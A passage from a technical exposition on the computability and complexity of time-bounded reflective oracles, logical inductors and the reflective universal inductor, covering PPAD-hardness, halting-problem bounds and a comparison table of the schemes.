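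The second theorem has the simpler proof. Suppose a computation makes m yes-or-no choices. A machine can make them at random, so it succeeds with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ if any sequence works and with probability 0 if none does. A single query about this machine, with a threshold strictly between 0 and 2⁻ᵐ, determines whether any sequence works. *Bounded Oracle Induction* uses this method to test whether a logical formula can be true. For a formula with 100 variables, the threshold is 2⁻¹⁰¹. If only one assignment makes the formula true, random guessing would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to find it.

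A threshold of 0 would fail because the success probability would equal the threshold whenever no sequence works, and the oracle could then answer at random.

For the first theorem, a long computation passes through a chain of machines. Each machine performs a few steps, writes the memory contents into a query about the next machine, and outputs the answer it receives. The last machine outputs the result, and the oracle returns it along the chain. Diffractor compares this to a chain of people who each do some work on a sheet of paper and pass it on.

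A commenter on the post called this proof unclear. The write-up uses the letter c for both the constant in the theorem and the number of steps per machine, and it omits the induction the argument depends on. The induction starts from the last machine, which outputs the result with certainty. The oracle must therefore give the previous machine that bit with certainty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier machine in the chain. The chain can be exponentially long, because 100 bits of memory can pass through up to 2¹⁰⁰ states. Its length doesn't break the rule about allowances, since the memory never grows and every machine has the same limit.

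The same idea proves more than either theorem (a derivation made in the text). Let W be a machine that receives a chess position on an n × n board and a number t, and determines whether White can force a win within t moves. If t is 0, W checks whether White has already won. Otherwise, W queries the oracle about itself for every position one move away, with t − 1 in place of t. W outputs 1 on White's turn if any of the answers is 1, and on Black's turn only if they all are.

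By induction on t, all the answers are correct and certain. W runs quickly even if t is exponentially large, because t has few digits. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. So a machine that runs in polynomial time can solve every such problem if it has an oracle with a polynomial limit. These include all problems that need only polynomial memory or polynomial nondeterministic time, so this result covers both of Diffractor's theorems when f is a polynomial.

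The commenter also wanted an upper bound on the power of these oracles, and we derive one here from the polynomial conditions. There are fewer than 2ᶜ⁺¹ queries of length at most C, and we can write out all the conditions in space exponential in C. John Canny proved in 1988 that an algorithm can decide whether such a system has a solution using memory polynomial in the system's length. We can add the condition that a particular machine, using the table, outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3, and check whether a solution still exists. Any problem that a polynomial-time machine solves with every such oracle is therefore solvable in exponential memory. The exact power lies between exponential time and exponential memory.

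The lower bound also limits how fast an algorithm can compute the oracle. Some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm, by the time hierarchy theorem. So no algorithm can compute a C-limited oracle's answers, even to within 1/3, in time polynomial in C.

### The cost of a short list

A full table quickly becomes too large to write down. At C = 60, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ strings could be queries, although a machine can't even write out its own code in 60 steps. It is more practical to answer a short list of queries about machines that only query one another, like the two players above.

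The simplest method is to try every combination of answers on a grid. With a step of 0.01, each answer has 101 possible values, so n queries give 101ⁿ combinations. There are 10,201 combinations for 2 queries, about 1.1 × 10²⁰ for 10, and about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ for 20.

The test must allow some error because an exact solution may fall between grid points. Rounding changes each entry by at most 0.005, so the output probabilities of a machine that makes m calls change by at most 0.005m. At least one grid point therefore passes a test with that tolerance. But a table that passes may still be far from any exact solution.

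For example, suppose a machine outputs a fair coin flip 98% of the time, and otherwise outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself at p = 1/2. If the entry is v, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.51 − 0.02v. The only exact solution is v = 1/2, but a tolerance of 0.01 allows every v from 0 to 1. A second machine that outputs the oracle's answer about the first might then output 1 every time instead of half the time.

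Finding an approximately consistent table is therefore a different problem from finding a table close to an exact solution. Computer scientists place the corresponding problems for Nash equilibria in different complexity classes.

### PPAD and approximate consistency

Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD in 1994 as a class of problems that always have a solution because of an argument about paths. One such problem involves a network of one-way links, too large to write out, in which each point has at most one link in and at most one link out. A short program returns the links of any point. We start from a point with a link out but no link in, and must find another point that has only one link. Such a point exists because the network is finite, so the path from the starting point has to end somewhere. But if the points have 100-bit names, following the path might take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and nobody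 knows a shortcut that always works. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and is as hard as any problem in the class.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng extended this to two players in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2009). Most researchers think that PPAD-complete problems have no efficient algorithm, but this is unproved.

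The game that Fallenstein and colleagues construct from a list of queries shows that an equilibrium-finding algorithm can find the oracle's answers. To show that finding the answers is hard, we need to go in the other direction. A newer problem from Argyrios Deligkas, John Fearnley, Alexandros Hollender and colleagues makes this easy. In *Pure-Circuit* (2022), they consider circuits that may contain loops, in which each point can have the value 0, 1 or "undecided". There are two kinds of gate:

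- A NOR gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. In all other cases, its output can have any value.
- A PURIFY gate copies its input to two outputs. If the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

They prove that finding values that satisfy all the gates is PPAD-complete.

A list of queries can represent any such circuit, even if the oracle makes large errors (derived in the text). Suppose the oracle can miss thresholds by a margin δ and give wrong answers with probability η, with δ and η fixed below 1/2. Each point in the circuit gets a query at p = 1/2. An entry of at least 1 − η represents 1, an entry of at most η represents 0, and anything between represents "undecided".

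The machine for each gate output estimates the gate's input entries by repeating the queries many times. For NOR, it outputs 0 if either estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. For PURIFY, the two output machines compare their estimates with different cutoffs between η and 1 − η. The input entry can't be very close to both cutoffs, so at least one machine outputs a particular bit with probability close to 1. Since δ is below 1/2, the tolerant conditions then force a definite value at that output.

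Answering a list of queries this loosely is therefore as hard as any problem in PPAD. An unlimited oracle remains uncomputable even with errors below 1/2 allowed. A time-bounded oracle is computable, but no known algorithm answers every list efficiently.

### FIXP and exact answers

Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced FIXP, the class of problems that amount to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Their paper *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (2010) proves that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete for games with three or more players. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have a rational equilibrium, but some three-player games with rational payoffs have only irrational ones.

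The relevant class for reflective oracles is the one for games with three or more players, because the game of Fallenstein and colleagues has three players for a single machine that makes one call. The game has five players for the machine with the answer 1/√2, which makes two calls.

Etessami and Yannakakis also prove that even getting close to an exact equilibrium is hard. For three or more players, an algorithm that could reliably come within a small constant distance of one could also decide whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. The sum and the whole number may agree to a great many digits, and nobody has found an efficient way to decide in general which is larger.

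### Why the liar argument no longer applies

No algorithm computes an unlimited oracle, because a machine T could run that algorithm to find the oracle's answer about T and then output the opposite. An algorithm does exist for an oracle with limit C, so we can write T in that case.

If T finished within C steps, the contradiction would return. T must therefore take more than C steps, provided the query about it is short enough for the limit (a derivation made in the text). The oracle's conditions then treat T as having no output, so any answer about it is acceptable.

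The oracle needs a limit on query length as well as running time because T might otherwise avoid the long computation by storing the oracle's answers in its own code. For a fixed C, a program can store the whole finite table and look up an answer quickly. But a program that stores an entry for every query of length at most C is much longer than C, so a query about it exceeds the limit.

An oracle with a large enough limit C′ must be right about T. This causes no contradiction because T does the opposite of what the C-limited oracle answers, so the C′-limited oracle can give T's actual output. A machine that contradicts the C′-limited oracle would have to take more than C′ steps, and the same holds for each higher limit.

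Diffractor expected these oracles to lead to a reflective version of AIXItl, a computable form of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but left this for later work. Such an agent can use the oracle's answers about other agents that stay within the time limit, but computing the oracle itself would take it over the limit. If it did so anyway, the oracle would no longer be guaranteed to be right about that agent, and other agents could not rely on the oracle's answers about it. The oracle therefore has to come from outside the group of agents that use it, or cover only machines much simpler than those agents.

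A comment under *World-models containing self-models* raises a related objection to modeling bounded agents with reflective oracles. A realistic theory has to explain how a weak agent can reason about a smarter one, and reflective oracles don't. The time-bounded version doesn't either, since its answers are only guaranteed for machines within its own limit.

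## Logical induction and reflective universal induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to statements about any program, including the algorithm itself, with no limit on the program's runtime. However, its guarantees hold only in the long run. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by contrast, introduces a new oracle that is consistent from the start but uncomputable.

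### The logical induction criterion

The algorithm sets prices in a market for sentences of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents expresses a probability of 70%. Each day the algorithm sets new prices, and a separate program, the deductive process, adds to a finite list of proved sentences.

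Each day a trader buys or sells shares of certain sentences. The amounts must be continuous functions of the prices so far, including that day's. A trader is efficient if it outputs its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values that is consistent with the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth under these assignments never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

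Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. After nine days its net worth could be as low as −$4.50, if the sentence turned out to be false. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so after 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead. This market fails the criterion because the trader can make unlimited profit with limited risk.

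Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ does. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment.

The criterion therefore pushes prices to reflect any pattern an efficient trader could use. For example, if an efficient method lists programs that all halt, the price of "the n-th program halts" on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the programs run far longer than the algorithm has had time to simulate. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this as outpacing the deductive process. This result partly answers the objection that reflective oracles don't explain how a weak reasoner can think about a stronger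 one.

### Finding each day's prices

With only one trader, the algorithm can look for prices at which the trader has nothing to gain. The trader's strategy for the day mentions finitely many sentences, so their prices form a point in a finite-dimensional cube. Garrabrant and colleagues define a map that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1.

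The map is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point. At the fixed point, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit whichever sentences are true.

On day n, the algorithm searches lists of rational prices for one at which the trader's profit is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under every truth assignment. It doesn't need the exact fixed point, because some list near it passes this test, and each list can be tested in finite time. The trader's total profit over all days is then less than $1.

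To handle all efficient traders at once, the algorithm gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could push the trader's losses past it. It then combines the budgeted traders into a single trading firm, including more of them each day. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. The algorithm sets prices that the firm cannot exploit, so no efficient trader can exploit them either.

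An example derived in the text shows why the algorithm searches for prices instead of applying the map repeatedly. The sentence is "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents", and a trader buys 100 · (0.8 − v) shares of it at price v, selling if this number is negative. The fixed point is 0.8. If we start from a price of 0, the trader buys 80 shares and the map moves the price to 1. The trader then sells 20 shares and the map moves the price back to 0, so it alternates forever, as the liar's entry did under repeated correction.

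A trader who bought one share whenever the price was below 80 cents and sold one otherwise would trade at every price. The continuity requirement rules out such traders, much as letting a reflective oracle randomize at a tie prevents the liar's contradiction.

### Sentences about their own prices

Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below p", where p is a fixed rational number between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to p as n grows. In outline, if the price were below p by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would all be true, and a trader could profit by buying them. If it were above p by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling.

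With a reflective oracle, the liar machine at threshold p also outputs 1 with probability exactly p, because the oracle randomizes. The market is not random. Each χₙ is either true or false, and anyone who computes the price on day n can find out which. But the price is so close to p that efficient traders can't predict which side of p it will fall on. For p = 0.8, the fraction of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it converges to 80%.

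This difference explains why a logical inductor can be computable. A machine Tₙ, similar to the one that rules out a computable reflective oracle, can compute the price on day n of the sentence "Tₙ outputs 1", then output 1 if the price is below 50 cents and 0 otherwise. That sentence is χₙ with p = 1/2. A reflective oracle would have to answer correctly and with certainty, but the market can price the sentence at about 50 cents, an error of about half a dollar. The price moves to 0 or $1 only later, after the deductive process has proved or disproved the sentence.

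The market also gives accurate prices to ordinary statements about its own prices. For any efficiently listed sequence of sentences φₙ, let ψₙ be the statement that the price of φₙ on day n is between 60 and 70 cents. The price of ψₙ on day n is close to $1 if the price of φₙ is inside this range by more than a small margin, and close to $0 if it is outside by more than that margin. Both the margin and the error in the price of ψₙ shrink to 0 as n grows. Within the margin around each endpoint, the price of ψₙ may be inaccurate, whereas a reflective oracle's answer is unconstrained only when the probability in question exactly equals the query's threshold.

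Another theorem is about trust in later prices. Roughly, if we condition today's beliefs on a sentence's later price being above 95 cents, the sentence has probability at least about 95%. The theorem uses a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one because of sentences like "my price on that later day will be below 50 cents". This sentence is false if the later price is exactly 50 cents, so the market gives it a probability near 0 conditional on that price. But its conditional probability is about 1/2 if we know only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents.

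### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on convergence. If the firm's strategy mentions 20 sentences, there are about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ possible price lists in whole cents, and the search may need much finer prices.

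Finding one day's prices for an arbitrary strategy is as hard as any problem in PPAD (derived in the text). The strategy can encode one of the circuits that Deligkas and colleagues use, with a sentence for each point. For each gate, the trader buys a number of shares equal to the gate's output minus the current price, or sells shares if the difference is negative. Limiting the profit to 2⁻¹⁰ dollars then keeps each price within 1/32 of its gate's output, which is accurate enough to solve the circuit.

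No logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time (also derived in the text). If one did, an efficient trader could compute the day's price for χₙ and so find out whether χₙ is true. With p = 0.8, the trader could exploit the market by buying true sentences and selling false ones at about 80 cents, waiting each time for the deductive process to settle the last sentence before trading in another. Under a weaker standard, such as one that gives traders only time proportional to n², the algorithm could run faster, but its prices would reflect fewer patterns.

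The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. A market that prices every sentence at 0 for the first million days can still meet the criterion.

The price of each sentence converges, but no computable function gives a day after which it stays within a chosen distance of its limit. "Logical Induction" proves that if Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. The rest of the argument is derived here and assumes that Peano arithmetic proves nothing false. The limiting price of "this program halts" is 1 if the program halts and below 1 if it never halts. If such a function existed, we could compute limiting prices to any precision. We could then decide whether any program halts by running it while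 computing this price more and more precisely, until either the program halted or the price turned out to be below 1. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The limiting prices are therefore enough to solve the halting problem. They are also limit computable, so computing them is exactly as hard as solving the halting problem. Computing some reflective oracle requires less computational power, because any PA degree is enough.

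### The reflective universal inductor

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes the reflective universal inductor, or RUI, as an alternative to reflective oracles. The RUI is a predictor ρ that mixes many hypotheses about the whole universe, including the agent. Each hypothesis is a machine that outputs the agent's alternating actions and observations as bits. The mixture can use Solomonoff's weights.

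The machines can query an oracle about whether ρ gives a bit b a probability greater than a rational number p after a history h. As with a reflective oracle, the answer must be correct unless that probability equals p. The definition is circular because ρ is a mixture of machines that use this oracle, but the paper proves that such an oracle exists for every lower semicomputable choice of weights that gives each machine positive weight.

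Unlike a reflective oracle, which answers questions about any single machine, the RUI oracle answers questions only about the mixture. The RUI also leaves out the probability that machines lose by looping. For the machine M from the first section, which loops a quarter of the time, a mixture built with a reflective oracle includes the probability that the oracle assigns to make up the missing quarter. In the RUI, M contributes only its original probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, as in ordinary Solomonoff induction.

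In return, the RUI limits how many oracle calls its machines can make. Before writing each bit, a machine must compute a number N without using the oracle, and can then make at most N calls. It can otherwise run for any length of time. Computing the exact value of an action can take infinitely many calls, so the agents use approximate values and a finite planning horizon, and improve both over time. All the agents must also use the same prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can have different ones. The paper develops a second version of its theory with reflective oracles, in which agents can plan over an infinite future.

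The RUI's forecasts converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities in every universe in its class. We can compare this with the other two schemes using a machine that queries the oracle at every step about whether ρ gives a 1 a probability above 0.8, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the forecast is above 0.8, the next bit is certainly 0, and if it is below 0.8, the next bit is certainly 1, so in both cases the forecast is wrong by at least 0.2. Since the errors converge to 0, the forecast must be exactly 0.8 at all but finitely many steps (a derivation made in the text). A market price only has to approach 0.8, while a reflective oracle makes the liar's probability exactly 0.8 from the start.

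### How uncomputable the RUI is

The paper calls its agents "incomputable". It aims to add uncomputable universes to the class only where self-prediction requires them, ideally staying at a low level of the arithmetical hierarchy. The following bounds are derived in the text.

If the weights and their sum are computable, computing the RUI oracle is at least as hard as solving the halting problem. The oracle's answers determine ρ's probabilities for the first bit, and these give the sum, over all machines, of each machine's weight times its probability of outputting a first bit. To decide whether a program e halts, let E be a machine that runs e and then outputs a bit. We compute the sum precisely, then run all the machines and add up the contributions we find. Once the part still missing is smaller than E's weight, e will never halt if it hasn't already.

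The same argument shows why the machines need a limit on oracle calls. Suppose there were no limit, and let T be a machine that runs all the *other* machines and compares their contributions with the total. If T establishes that its own probability of producing a bit is below 0.3, it produces one. T has to estimate some probabilities by sampling, but it can keep its overall chance of error below 5%.

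If T's probability of producing a bit is below 0.3, T eventually establishes this and almost certainly produces a bit. If the probability is 0.3 or more, T produces a bit only by mistake, so the probability is below 0.05. Both cases are contradictory. A restricted machine can't do what T does because it doesn't know in advance how many calls it will need.

Because calls are limited, a halting oracle can compute, to any precision, how a machine's output probabilities depend on the RUI oracle's answers. A program with a halting oracle can therefore run a search like the one from 2016 and reject faulty tables. The search converges to an RUI oracle, so at least one is in Δ3, a level above the limit computable functions. This upper bound leaves open whether any RUI oracle is limit computable.

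### A practical counterpart

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a trained sequence model, such as a transformer, as the practical counterpart of the RUI. A model trained on data from agents that predict one another can forecast without simulating an endless chain of mutual predictions. When its forecasts are poor, it can also reason explicitly through a fixed number of steps of the form "I predict that you predict".

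This is an analogy and does not carry the RUI's guarantees. Gradient descent replaces exact Bayesian updating, and the paper leaves open the problem of training a network that reliably predicts a changing world in the way the theory requires. A practical approximation would probably also lose the grain of truth, since its hypotheses would no longer include the agents that use it. It is unknown whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse.

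The paper constructs an environment in which an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead never converges to a best response to its own beliefs, even with the ideal predictor. The result also applies to Self-AIXI and disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that such failures would occur only in exotic cases. A footnote credits Wyeth with pointing out Self-AIXI's failure at about the same time, though without a rigorous proof.

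In an online discussion of the paper, Wyeth described the RUI as halfway between Solomonoff induction with reflective oracles and logical induction. The description is fair in that the RUI is a Bayesian mixture with an oracle, like the reflective mixture, and answers questions about its own forecasts, as a logical inductor does. It doesn't hold for computability, because a logical inductor is computable and the RUI, at least with computable weights, is harder to compute than some reflective oracles.

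One of the paper's authors replied that the team had drawn on work by Abram Demski and Garrabrant on embedded agency, by Kalai and Lehrer in the 1990s, and by Leike on reflective oracles, as well as its own experiments with systems that predict their own actions. The author said the team had done most of its work before the extended paper by Wyeth and colleagues appeared, had reached some similar results independently, and was about to start working more closely with Wyeth.

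The table compares the schemes, including results derived in the text.

| Scheme | Computability | Self-consistency | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracle | Not computable; some are limit computable | Exact | A PA degree is necessary and sufficient |
| 2016 search, stopped at a finite stage | Computable | Eventual; the current table may be a dead end | No computable bound on the wait for a correct table |
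| Time-bounded reflective oracle with limit C | Computable | Exact, but bounded to machines within the limit | More than polynomial time in C; short lists are PPAD-hard even with large errors |
| Logical inductor | Computable each day; limiting prices are as hard as the halting problem | Eventual | More than polynomial time in n; no computable rate of convergence |
| Reflective universal inductor | Not computable; at least one oracle is in Δ3 | Exact about its own forecasts | At least the halting problem, if the weights and their sum are computable |
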